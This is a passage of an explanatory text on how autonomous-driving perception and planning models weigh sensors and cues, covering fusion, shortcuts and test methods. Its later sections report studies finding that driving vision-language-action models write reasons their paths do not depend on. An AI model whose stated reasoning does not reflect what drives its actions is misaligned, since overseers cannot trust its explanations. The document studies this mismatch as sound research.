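Software can test for this by comparing the two readings. They are 27 metres apart, nearly seven times the camera's typical error, which would almost never happen if both stated errors were right. But the test can't identify the wrong reading without further evidence, for example from radar. If the software recognizes the smoke and raises the lidar's stated error to 10 metres, the same rule gives 38.3 metres. Engineers therefore have to state an error for every condition, but they can do so only for conditions they have thought of. An advantage of the rule is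 that anyone can look up the weights after a crash and recalculate the answer.

### Weights that a network learns

MambaFusion keeps the form of this rule but lets training fill in the numbers. For each cell of the grid, a small network takes in the density of lidar points, the distance from the car and several other indicators, along with the features themselves, and outputs a number g between 0 and 1. Other small networks output a variance for each sensor. With C for the camera's features and L for the lidar's, the fused features are

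(gC/σ_C² + (1 − g)L/σ_L²) / (g/σ_C² + (1 − g)/σ_L²)

Training sets g and the variances in this formula to whatever values lower the detector's overall error, so the variances aren't measurements. An engineer who logs g = 0.2 and equal variances for a cell can't conclude that the camera supplied a fifth of the answer, because an earlier step has already mixed lidar information into the numbers that the formula treats as the camera's. Later layers may also amplify some of the fused numbers and multiply others by nearly zero.

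The learned weights also depend on the training examples. If the lidar is accurate in nearly all of them, relying more on its features reduces the error, so training increases their influence. If the examples contain no smoke, training does not teach the network to reduce that influence in smoke.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector with a camera branch, a lidar branch and a fused branch, and a small network picks one of them for each candidate object. They trained the network by degrading one sensor and rewarding the choice of the other. An engineer can log which branch the network picked for a pedestrian, but the log doesn't show why it picked that branch or, if it picked the fused branch, how much each sensor counted.

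### What cameras and lidar find on their own

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* that such weights are impossible to audit. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes and recorded which objects each one found, rather than examining the inside of the fusion networks. The scenes come mainly from nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore by cars with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. People had already marked the objects in the scenes with boxes. A detector got credit for finding an object if its own box overlapped the marked box enough when seen from above.

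The main analysis covers 187,544 objects. The table gives the percentage of objects in each group that were found by both detectors, by only one, or by neither.

| Objects | Camera only | Lidar only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.6 | 22.4 | 37.8 | 31.2 |
| Cars | 5.3 | 19.6 | 52.1 | 23.0 |
| Trucks | 2.9 | 24.2 | 46.5 | 26.4 |
| Pedestrians | 13.7 | 20.8 | 28.4 | 37.1 |
| Bicycles | 14.2 | 18.5 | 21.3 | 46.0 |
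| Traffic cones | 16.8 | 14.3 | 30.2 | 38.7 |
| 0–10 m away | 10.4 | 13.5 | 70.9 | 5.2 |
| 10–30 m | 11.3 | 22.8 | 46.2 | 19.7 |
| 30–50 m | 7.7 | 26.9 | 30.2 | 35.2 |
| Over 50 m | 3.8 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 58.3 |

In total, the camera detector found 46.4% of the objects and the lidar detector found 60.2%. These are public research detectors working with a fairly coarse lidar, and they did far better close to the car, so the 31.2% of objects that neither found is not an estimate of what a robotaxi misses.

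The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, because a truck reflects many laser pulses at distances where a cone reflects hardly any. Cones are the only type of object in the table for which the camera detector did better overall.

In Cao and colleagues' results, the lidar detector's advantage varies with both an object's size and its distance. The detector trails by 2.5 percentage points for cones and leads by 21 for trucks, and its lead grows from 3 points within 10 metres to 19 points at 30 to 50 metres. These figures don't fully support their conclusion that size, and not distance, determines which sensor finds an object.

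The camera is most useful as a backup right next to the car. Within 10 metres it found two thirds of the objects that the lidar detector missed, but beyond 50 metres it found only 6% of them. The researchers also stress that the camera-only share peaks between 10 and 30 metres, where designers usually assume that lidar is superior, though the peak is slight, at 11.3% compared with 10.4% closer in.

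The lidar detector's lead was also larger behind the car (20 points) than in front of it (7 points), probably because the rear camera's wider lens leaves fewer pixels for each object. A car with a different rear camera might not show this difference.

The same figures show that adding a second sensor for redundancy helps, but less than multiplying the failure rates suggests. If the two detectors' misses were unrelated, both would miss 53.6% × 39.8%, or about 21%, of the objects. They actually both missed 31.2%. Distance explains part of the gap, since faraway objects are hard for both, but even within each distance band the misses coincide more often than unrelated misses would. Within 10 metres, both would miss 2.9% of the objects if their misses were unrelated, but they both missed 5.2%.

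### Dividing the credit between sensors

At least one of the two detectors found 68.8% of the objects. Their separate rates, 46.4% and 60.2%, add up to 106.6% because they count twice the objects that both detectors found. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its players, avoids this double counting. A sensor's Shapley value is the improvement in the result when that sensor is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the sensors.

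A sensor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in each order the sensors can join. The camera adds 46.4 points if it comes first and 8.6 if it joins the lidar, so its value is 27.5. The lidar adds 60.2 points if it comes first and 22.4 if it comes second, so its value is 41.3. The two values add up to 68.8, the total gain from using both sensors. Each sensor gets full credit for the objects that only it found and half the credit for those that both found.

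For n sensors, the Shapley value of sensor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other sensors, |S| is the number of sensors in the set, and v is the result the set achieves.

The calculation with 27.5 and 41.3 applies to two separate detectors whose results are pooled, not to a network that fuses sensor data. A fusion network may find objects that neither detector finds alone, or miss some that one of them finds. To calculate Shapley values for such a network, engineers would have to run it with every combination of sensors. Waymo's sixth-generation suite has 23 cameras, lidars and radars, which gives more than eight million combinations, and most would be unlike anything in the network's training data.

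Cao and colleagues instead apply Shapley values to the objects' attributes. They trained a program to predict which detectors would find an object from attributes such as its type, size, distance and number of lidar points, then divided the credit for the predictions among those attributes. The number of lidar points mattered most within 10 metres, the type of object at 10 to 30 metres, its size at 30 to 50 metres, and its distance beyond that. Long distance and few lidar points together hurt detection more than the sum of their separate effects. The program was worst at predicting which objects only the camera would find, and these are the most important cases to identify when designing a rule for trusting the camera.

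The same data also give a simpler rule: of the objects more than 50 metres away with fewer than five lidar points, 91% were missed by both detectors. The pedestrian who returns 3 or 4 points at 100 metres is in that group.

### A map of each sensor's reliability

The next step was to turn these records into a map that a fusion detector can use. For each cell of the overhead grid, the map gives an estimate of each sensor's detection rate, the share of real objects it finds, based on the cell's distance, its direction and the density of lidar points there. An added layer computes a weight for each sensor from its features and multiplies it by the map's estimate raised to a power λ, which is learned in training. For example, if the features alone would give both sensors equal weight, and the map's estimates are 0.4 for the camera and 0.6 for the lidar, the final weights, scaled to add up to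 1, are 0.4 and 0.6 when λ is 1, or about 0.31 and 0.69 when λ is 2.

An engineer can inspect this map before the car drives and challenge any cell in it, which is an improvement on weights nobody can read. But training still determines how the features affect the weights and what the later layers do with the result, so the map makes only one part of the decision readable.

Cao and colleagues measured the benefit in mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for detectors, which is 100 for a perfect detector. A detector gives each box it draws a confidence level. As engineers lower the confidence they require, the detector finds more real objects but also draws more false boxes. Average precision is the share of boxes that are correct, averaged over the range of detection rates (the share of real objects found). The mAP averages this figure over all object types and, in nuScenes, over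 four limits on how far a box may be from its object.

The map raised the TransFusion detector's score from 67.5 to 68.8 and the BEVFusion detector's from 68.5 to 69.6. FUTR3D gained 0.4 points, and GAFusion's gain of 0.1 was not statistically significant. In BEVFusion, extra training without the map added only 0.3 points, and a random map lowered the score by 0.2, so the map's content matters. A map based only on distance and direction added 0.2 points. Including lidar point density raised the gain to 0.6, and fitting each distance band separately raised it to 1.1.

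According to the paper, GAFusion gained very little because its more adaptive fusion had already learned most of what the map contains. This is plausible, but GAFusion also started with the highest score, and the comparison covers only four detectors.

According to the paper, the map's percentages all depend on the two detectors used to produce them. The shares changed with weaker camera detectors, but the camera alone still found a larger share of pedestrians than of cars. The same difference appeared in two other datasets, KITTI and Waymo's, but the evidence for the peak at 10 to 30 metres comes only from nuScenes. The records cover missed objects but not false alarms or badly placed boxes, and they exclude radar.

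The method also leaves out weather and light, because they vary by scene and it needs facts about each object. This is a serious gap, since the choice between sensors matters most in fog, smoke and glare. Smoke could even distort the map, because it creates false lidar points that would raise the point density in a cell and might raise the lidar's rating.

### Removing a sensor

A more direct test is to switch off one sensor in a fused detector and measure how far its score falls. MambaFusion scores 74.9 mAP with all sensors working. Narayanan and colleagues report that it kept 85.2% of that score (about 64 mAP) without cameras and 67.3% (about 50 mAP) without lidar.

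Other detectors perform far worse when the lidar is missing. *LiteFusion* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them on nuScenes with the lidar features replaced by zeros.

| Detector | mAP with both sensors | mAP without lidar |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.5 |
| TransFusion | 66.3 | 11.6 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 |
| FUTR3D | 64.5 | 35.1 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 39.0 |
| LiteFusion-L | 67.8 | 39.2 |

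BEVFusion's score fell almost to zero even though its cameras were working normally. The images must have contained useful information, because BEVFormer, a camera-only detector, scores 41.9 on the same data. Ren and colleagues' LiteFusion adds lidar to a camera detector as a source of extra geometry. But the version built on BEVFormer scored 36.1 without lidar, below BEVFormer's own 41.9.

Training probably explains much of the difference between MambaFusion and BEVFusion, though their designs differ too. If both sensors work in every training example, the network doesn't need to be able to find objects from images alone. Lidar gives positions directly, so using it lowers the network's error fastest, and the camera features may end up only refining what the lidar has found. Narayanan and colleagues randomly dropped sensor inputs while training MambaFusion, with a probability of 0.15. When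 the lidar was blank, the network could lower its error only by making better use of the cameras, so it learned to use them on their own.

Engineers can therefore change how much a detector depends on lidar by retraining it, without changing the sensors. Shapley values also depend on how the detector was trained. MambaFusion's scores give Shapley values of about 31 points for the cameras and 44 for the lidar (assuming it would score zero with neither), but training with a different dropout rate would probably change the split.

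Dropout in training doesn't always help. In *ModalPatch*, Li, Ma and Li (2026) tested detectors while discarding camera and lidar inputs independently, each 30% of the time. The score of CMT, a detector whose developers had randomly masked camera inputs in training, fell from 70.1 to 42.9. BEVFusion's fell similarly, from 68.7 to 43.3. Training with missing camera inputs may not prepare a network for missing lidar inputs. UniBEV, designed for missing sensors, had the lowest score with all inputs available, 64.2, but fell only to 48.9.

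The result also depends on what replaces the missing data. Li and colleagues built an add-on that predicts the missing features from the previous six frames, and it raised CMT's score in the same test from 42.9 to 58.8. If a network was never trained on lidar grids filled with zeros, it fails partly because the input is unfamiliar and not just because information is missing.

A sensor that keeps sending bad data can do more harm than one that stops. In a standard set of simulated corruptions, random noise in the camera images lowered MambaFusion's score by only 0.3 points, while similar noise in the lidar data lowered it by 12.4. When the lidar lost part of its field of view, the score fell to 46.0, below its score of roughly 50 with no lidar at all. These figures come from separate tests, so the comparison is rough.

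### Faulty sensors in a complete driving system

Tian and colleagues injected sensor faults into Apollo in simulation to see how the car would drive, which a detector's score doesn't show. They modelled 16 camera faults, such as a broken lens or mud, and 8 lidar faults, such as a tilted housing or lost beams. They tested each fault in 100 scenarios, running every scenario with and without it, and counted a safety violation only if the fault-free run had none. Violations included collisions, speeding, running a red light, blocking other road users and failing to reach the destination.

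Lidar faults caused an average of 51 to 95 violations per 100 scenarios, and camera faults caused 0.2 to 34.2. The contrast was greatest for tilted sensors, with 95 violations for the lidar and 0.6 for the camera. Like the lidar in the smoke example, a tilted lidar gives precise but wrong positions, and Apollo's fusion did not use the images to correct them. Tian and colleagues' explanation is that Apollo gets the positions of obstacles from the lidar and uses the camera mainly to identify them.

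The system still needs the camera, even though the totals for camera faults were low. When a fault gave the images a reddish tint, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped. When the tint was yellowish, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove on. Lidar can't detect the colour of a light, so its data could not correct either mistake. Strong light was especially dangerous because it degraded both the camera and the lidar at once.

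The totals overstate the danger of ordinary faults, because a search program adjusted each fault to cause as many violations as possible. Tian and colleagues also repeated some of the cases with a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, they reproduced about 60% of the camera cases, 80% of the lidar cases and 92% of the strong-light cases. These rates apply only to cases that had already gone wrong in simulation.

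### Dependence under failure and reliance in normal driving

Removing or breaking a sensor shows how much a system depends on it when it fails. Reliance is how much the output would change if an input changed, and in normal driving the relevant changes are small. The two can differ greatly. In the inverse-variance example, the lidar has 99.9% of the weight, so if its reading shifts by one metre, the estimate shifts by 99.9 centimetres. But removing the lidar moves the estimate only from 40 metres to 42, a change of 5%, because the camera happens to give a similar reading. A removal test would therefore wrongly suggest that the lidar hardly matters.

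Redundancy hides reliance in detection too. Cao and colleagues ran two detectors, and 37.8% of objects were detected by both. If engineers pool the detectors' results, they can remove either sensor without losing any of these objects. A test that removes one sensor at a time would therefore show no reliance on either for these objects, although the system needs at least one of the two sensors to detect them.

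Engineers can measure reliance in normal driving by keeping both sensors running and making them disagree slightly. They might move all the lidar points on a parked car 50 centimetres farther away and leave the images unchanged. If the detector's box moves by 45 centimetres, the lidar has about 90% of the influence on the estimated distance to the car in that scene. The figure could be quite different for a pedestrian, or for the same car in rain.

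## How to find out which cues a driving model relies on

Making two sensors disagree shows how much a driving system relies on each one, but not which parts of a sensor's data it uses. A camera image of a pedestrian may also show a crosswalk and the brake lights of the car ahead, and a driving model may brake because of any of the three. Some cues are shortcuts, meaning they predict the right answer in the training data but are not the reason it is right. Researchers look for shortcuts by drawing heat maps, changing one cue at a time, and examining the numbers inside the network.

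### Heat maps

A heat map colours each pixel of an image, or each point of a lidar point cloud, by how much it seems to matter to one output. The quickest way to make one is to calculate, for each pixel xᵢ, how much an output y, such as the braking command, would change if that pixel changed slightly. The pixel's importance is the size of this rate of change, |∂y/∂xᵢ|. Training uses the same arithmetic, but for the model's weights instead of pixels.

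Slopes are misleading when two cues duplicate each other. Suppose a model's braking score is a + b, capped at 1, where a is 1 if a pedestrian is visible and b is 1 if a crosswalk is visible. When both are visible, a + b is 2, so the score is capped at 1. Reducing a or b slightly doesn't change the score, so both slopes are zero and both cues look unimportant on the heat map.

An occlusion map uses larger changes. The program covers part of the input, runs the model again and records how far the output moves. Covering only the pedestrian or only the crosswalk would leave the score at 1, so the program has to hide random combinations of cues. If it hides each cue half the time, the score is always 1 in runs that show the pedestrian and averages 0.5 in runs that hide her. The difference, 0.5, measures her importance to the score, and the crosswalk gets the same figure.

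Schinagl and colleagues applied this idea to lidar detectors in *OccAM's Laser* (2022). Their program deletes a random selection of points, runs the detector and compares the new boxes with the original one. After many repetitions, it rates each point by how closely the new boxes matched the original in the runs that kept that point. The program needs only the detector's outputs, so it works on detectors whose weights are secret.

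But deleting points creates scenes that no lidar could record. If a pedestrian walked away, the lidar would record the ground behind her, but deleting her points leaves that patch empty. A detector that relies on the empty patch may still find her, and the map cannot show this because it has no points to colour there.

Some heat maps hardly depend on the model they are supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a valid heat map should change. Heat maps of plain slopes (gradients) passed this test. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that gives much cleaner pictures, mostly traced edges, and its maps stayed nearly the same after the later layers had been randomized. In a road scene,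 the strongest edges belong to cars, people and lane markings, so a method that traces edges would produce a convincing heat map even if the driving model did not rely on those objects.

Even a valid heat map shows where the important pixels are, but not what information the model uses from them. If the map highlights a pedestrian, the model might be using her shape, her dark coat or her position at the kerb.

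### Changing one cue

A researcher can answer that question more directly with an intervention, which means changing one cue and measuring how the output changes, as in the test that shifts a parked car's lidar points. In the pedestrian example, the researcher needs four versions of the image, showing both the woman and the crosswalk, only the woman, only the crosswalk, and neither. If the model brakes hard for an empty crosswalk but barely brakes for a woman on a road without one, it relies on the crosswalk.

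A model may also react to the editing itself, so the researcher needs a control, such as an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the image. Software that erases a car may leave behind its shadow or the red glow of its tail lights on wet asphalt. An intervention only tests cues that somebody has thought of changing.

### Probing internal representations

Probing tests whether a fact, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead, can be read from the numbers inside the network. The researcher runs the driving model on labelled scenes and saves the list of numbers h that one layer produces for each scene. She then trains a very simple model, the probe, to predict the fact from h. A linear probe calculates w·h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant, and predicts yes if the result is positive. If the probe does well on new scenes, the layer contains that fact in an easily readable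 form.

A large probe can succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore proposed also training the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those almost as easily, its success with the real labels is weak evidence about what the network represents.

A successful probe does not show that the planner uses the information. To test whether it does, the researcher can scale w to length 1, erase the component of h that the probe reads by replacing h with h − (w·h)w, and pass the result to the later layers. If the planned path changes, the later layers were using that component. If the path stays the same, the planner may still be using a second copy of the information held elsewhere in the network.

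### Braking because the brake light is on

A well-known example of a driving shortcut comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Imitation learning trains a model to copy what a human driver did in recorded situations. In the example, the camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts many video frames, so the light is already on in nearly all the frames where the driver is braking. A model can therefore match the recordings almost perfectly by braking only when it detects the light. On the road, the light comes on only after the model brakes, so the model never starts braking.

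*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) expresses the mistake in probabilities. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. If somebody switched the light on by hand, an intervention written as do(light on), the driver would brake no more often than usual, so P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake), which is far below 1. Recordings alone give P(brake | light on) but not P(brake | do(light on)). *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that a hazard on the road causes both events, since it makes the driver brake, which turns on the light.

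Besides the dashboard light thought experiment, de Haan and colleagues cite a real comparison by Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained two models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The models were identical except that one also received the car's recent path. That model predicted held-out recordings better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 compared with 0.99. When the models drove, however, it covered about half the distance the other did and averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs, but the model that received the path did worse on every driving measure.

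De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then run it on the task with different subsets and keep the one that performs best. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs, so their version of the video game Pong, with 30 inputs, had about a billion. They tried a small sample and estimated each input's contribution by linear regression. The method recovered most of the lost performance in simple control tasks and two of three Atari games. They did not try it on driving, where testing a wrong subset could cause a crash.

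Later researchers have disagreed about the diagnosis. Wen and colleagues (2020) treated the problem as copying the driver's previous action, and trained networks to discard information about that action. Spencer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that the problem stems from feedback rather than confused causes. In their view, a model's own actions change its later inputs, which then no longer resemble the recordings. Under both accounts, a model can do well on recordings and still drive badly.

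### Cars that stay stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues found a shortcut of this kind in a model driving in CARLA, a widely used simulator. The model received a camera image, the car's current speed and a command such as "turn left". In the training data, a car that was standing still at one moment was nearly always standing still at the next. The model learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so after stopping at a red light it sometimes never set off again.

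In one study, researchers counted the test drives that timed out with the car standing still for at least the last eight seconds. The share of these failures grew as they increased the training data from 2 hours to 100. Most of the extra hours repeated the same correlation, which strengthened the shortcut.

To correct this, they trained the image-processing part of the network to also predict the car's speed from the picture. The network then had to learn visual signs of motion, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light, and could depend less on the speed reading. The table gives the percentage of successful drives in a town and weather that were new to the model.

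| Traffic | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 13 | 24 |

The gain was large on empty roads and negligible in regular traffic. Some cars still stayed stopped, and Codevilla and colleagues say the remedy is not a final solution. TransFuser, a later CARLA model that combines camera and lidar, has a hand-written rule that makes the car creep forward when it has stood still for too long. The rule gets the car moving but doesn't change what the network relies on.

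Codevilla and colleagues also noticed that their model reacted better to other vehicles whose type and colour were common in the training data.

### Steering towards the navigation target

By 2023, the leading CARLA models stayed on their routes surprisingly well, although their developers had done little to teach them to recover from steering errors. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) traced this to the models' route input, a series of target points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average.

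"Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models" compares two versions of TransFuser, one trained with target points along the route and the other with simple commands such as "turn right". With commands, the model completed 56% of the route on average and strayed from it 0.86 times per kilometre. With target points, it completed 84% and never strayed. When cars were forced out of their lanes, the planned path bent towards the nearest target point. The models had learned to steer towards these points because the recorded driver always passed through them. This corrected any steering error every 30 metres or so.

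If the next target point lies beyond a bend, the same behavior makes the car cut the corner into the oncoming lane. TransFuser also outputs an overhead map of the road. In one such case the map was quite accurate, so a probe would have found the shape of the road inside the network, but the planned path still ran across the wrong lane.

Jaeger and colleagues suspected a step that averaged the network's features over the whole overhead grid, which discards most of the information about where things are. They replaced it with a transformer decoder, whose layers can draw on individual cells of the grid. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated cameras, labelled with the correct path back to the lane, cut these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre. The redesigned model stayed in its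 lane at a turn where the old one had cut the corner, though the overall figures also reflect other kinds of error.

*LEAD* (Nguyen et al., 2025) found that a single target point still gives a CARLA model too little information about its route and limits how well it drives.

### Planning from the car's own speed

Codevilla's and Jaeger's teams let their models drive in a simulator, where a mistake changes what the model receives next. Singh (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving using Deep Learning*, calls this closed-loop evaluation. In open-loop evaluation, the model plans a path for a recorded scene and is scored on how close that path is to the human driver's. The model never drives the path it plans, so it doesn't have to deal with the results of its errors.

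In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined this second kind of test on the nuScenes dataset. They built a small network, Ego-MLP, that received only a navigation command and the car's "ego status" (its speed, acceleration and turning rate), with no images. Its planned positions were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's. The average was 0.37 metres for VAD, a far more complex end-to-end model that used six cameras as well as ego status.

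They then altered VAD's inputs without changing the model. The last two columns give the percentage of planned paths that hit another road user or a road boundary.

| Model and input | Path error (metres) | Hits road user (%) | Hits road boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, normal input | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| VAD, blank images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| VAD, speed reading halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
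| VAD, speed reading set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |

When given blank images, VAD detected no objects, but its path error rose by only 9 centimetres. The main reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where keeping the current speed and direction is nearly always right.

The effect of the speed reading is harder to interpret, since any good planner should take the car's speed into account. With the reading set to zero, VAD planned to stay almost still, and its error three seconds ahead was 8.5 metres, roughly the distance the cars really covered. Halving the reading gave an error of 4.4 metres, and raising it by half gave 4.5. The planned distance was therefore close to the speed reading multiplied by time, even though the cameras still showed the true motion.

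Li and colleagues describe VAD's planning as largely unaffected by blank images. Its path error, the usual score, barely changed, but hits on road users rose by about 60% and hits on road boundaries by half, which shows that VAD did use its cameras.

They also trained their own planner with and without ego status, and the comparison suggests how the shortcut forms. Without ego status, the strongest activity in the planner's overhead grid was ahead of the car. With ego status, the planner trained much faster, and the activity was concentrated close around the car and often behind it, where there is little to plan for. This evidence is only suggestive, because strong activity in part of the grid doesn't prove that the planner uses it.

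Researchers have since built harder tests. For *NAVSIM* (2024), Dauner and colleagues removed scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction, and scored planned paths for collisions and progress instead of similarity to the human driver's path. A network without cameras scored about 66 out of 100, compared with 84 for TransFuser. On this test, cameras make a clear difference, although a model that detects nothing around the car can still earn most of the points.

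### Answers without images

Many recent driving models build on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Developers hope such a model can explain what it is doing. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether the answers depend on the images at all. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions and answers about road scenes, such as which way a given car is moving or what the driver should do next. They gave 12 models questions with clear images, 15 kinds of degraded images, and completely black images.

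Black images made little difference to some results. On open questions about planning, which another language model graded, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 75.8 with clear images and 73.2 with black ones. A grader may reward fluent writing, so the multiple-choice questions are a better test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to three-choice perception questions. Guessing would give about 33%, and people got 93% with clear images.

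| Model | Clear images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion weights | 59.0 | 56.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion weights | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion weights | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

Four of the seven models did about as well without images as with them, partly because the questions give the camera's name and the object's position in the picture. A model can use these to guess which way a car is probably going. It can also often be right by choosing the most common answer. In the dataset that DriveBench draws on, "going straight" was correct for 78.6% of questions about the car's own movement, so Xie and colleagues had to rebalance the answers.

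The other three models lost at least 20 percentage points, so the results don't support a general conclusion about vision-language models. The two versions of Qwen2-VL scored one point apart with clear images, and only the test with black images showed that one version relied on the images and the other hardly did.

On questions about the car's own behaviour, most models scored close to chance even with clear images, so removing the images could not show much. Xie and colleagues also found that many models gave more cautious answers when the question mentioned the defect. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points when the question said the scene was dark. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and DriveBench tests their answers, not their driving.

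### Whether stated reasons match the path

A vision-language-action model produces both a written reason and a path. It may write that it is slowing for a pedestrian and plan a path that slows down. The text and the path can agree without one depending on the other. As *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains, some designs compute both from the same visual features, partly because writing out the reasoning first is too slow for real-time driving.

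Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested how much a model's driving plan depends on its written reasoning. They edited the reasoning that a model had written for a scene, then made the model plan again from the edited text and the same images. They deleted the text, changed the decision (so that "nudge left" became "nudge right"), or inserted the decision from a different scene. As a control, they reworded the text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the rewording from the effects of the other edits.

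The table gives the resulting change in the path as a percentage of the change that blank camera images caused in the same model. The last column shows how often the original path ended on the side named in the original text. AutoVLA and ORION come from academic groups and the two Alpamayo models from Nvidia.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision changed | Decision from another scene | Path ends on stated side |
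|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 19.0 | 8.3 | 0.5 | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 7.4 | −0.7 | 0.9 | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 6.8 | 14.9 | 2.2 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path matched its stated decision 93% of the time, but changing the stated decision had little effect on the path. The most likely explanation is that the images and the driving instruction determine both the text and the path. The intervention shows that AutoVLA mostly doesn't act on its stated reasons, even though comparing the text with the path would suggest that it does.

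Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its path changed most when the meaning of its reasoning changed, but it went in the direction the reasoning stated in only 46% of cases, no better than chance. This figure may understate how often it follows its reasoning, because many of its decisions are small nudges within a lane, and on a road that bends right, a car that nudges left still ends up on the right. Deleting the reasoning had almost no effect, but contradicting it had a substantial one. A removal test alone would therefore have suggested that the reasoning hardly matters, as with the lidar in the inverse-variance example.

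ORION's result is less surprising, because its planner receives a summary from the language model and not the text itself.

Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the objects that three of the models had named as their reason. The new reasoning never mentioned the erased object, which suggests that the text depends on the images. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in the new text.

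Developers can train a model to make its written reasoning and path agree. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, first compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The paths often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse. The researchers then trained their own planner with an additional reward for consistency between the scene, the reasoning and the path. On German roads, which were not in the training data, 61% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43% for a version rewarded only for accurate paths. Its path error was about 4% higher.

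Google's Gemini model judged that consistency and had also supplied the labels for the program that calculated the reward. In a check on 100 examples, Gemini's judgments matched the majority judgment of human judges 87 to 95% of the time, depending on the kind of consistency. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a planner can produce consistent output even if it doesn't use its own text.

They also inserted hazards such as a falling cyclist into 66 scenes and checked whether the model both mentioned the hazard and reacted to it appropriately. Their planner did so in 7.6% of scenes (about five) and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6% (about three), so the 1.6-fold improvement they report is a difference of about two scenes. None of the models had been trained on computer-generated images, which may have lowered all the scores.

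Another approach is to check the model's text against its planned path while the car is driving. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), the main difficulty is that the text refers to things in the scene, such as a van to yield to, while the path is a list of coordinates. This check could catch Alpamayo planning to go right after writing "left". It would miss AutoVLA's problem, because AutoVLA's text and path agree.

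### Whether good performance is enough

An engineer might object that nobody needs to know which cues a model relies on if it drives well. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked, and driving examiners don't ask candidates which cues they use.

A model that relies on a shortcut passes every test in which the shortcut predicts the right answer. Imagine one model that brakes for pedestrians and another that brakes for crosswalks. If every pedestrian in the test is on a crosswalk and every crosswalk has a pedestrian on it, the two models get identical scores, and a million more scenes of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. If one scene in 1,000 breaks the pattern, the second model still scores 99.9%, but it would fail to brake for people who cross where there is no crosswalk, as the woman in Tempe did. Ego-MLP and the smaller Qwen2-VL are real examples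 of models that matched models that had more information on the usual test.

Even with better tests, it helps to know which cues a model relies on. A test exposes a shortcut only if it breaks the right correlation, and a road scene contains far too many correlations to break them all. Engineers who know what the model relies on can choose which ones to break first. Some failures are visible without this knowledge. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their cars stayed stopped by letting them drive, without using a heat map.

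Developers who know which cues a model relies on also know what to repair. Singh observes that when an end-to-end model makes mistakes, developers find it extremely hard to make a targeted improvement and resort to training it on more data. More data made the problem worse for the cars that stayed stopped.

The objection is right about reliable shortcuts. Aiming at target points raised TransFuser's route completion by 28 percentage points, and an operator could reasonably accept that shortcut if its maps always put the points in the correct lane and close enough together. But the operator has to know about the shortcut to realize that a map error could send the car into oncoming traffic.

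## How to test perception when the correct output is unknown

An engineer can find out what a detector relies on by changing its input and measuring how the output changes. To judge whether the output is correct, she also needs to know the right answer. Testers call any way of judging correctness an oracle. A program that sorts names can be checked by an oracle of a few lines of code that verify the order. For a detector, the oracle is usually a person who has drawn a box around every object in the scene.

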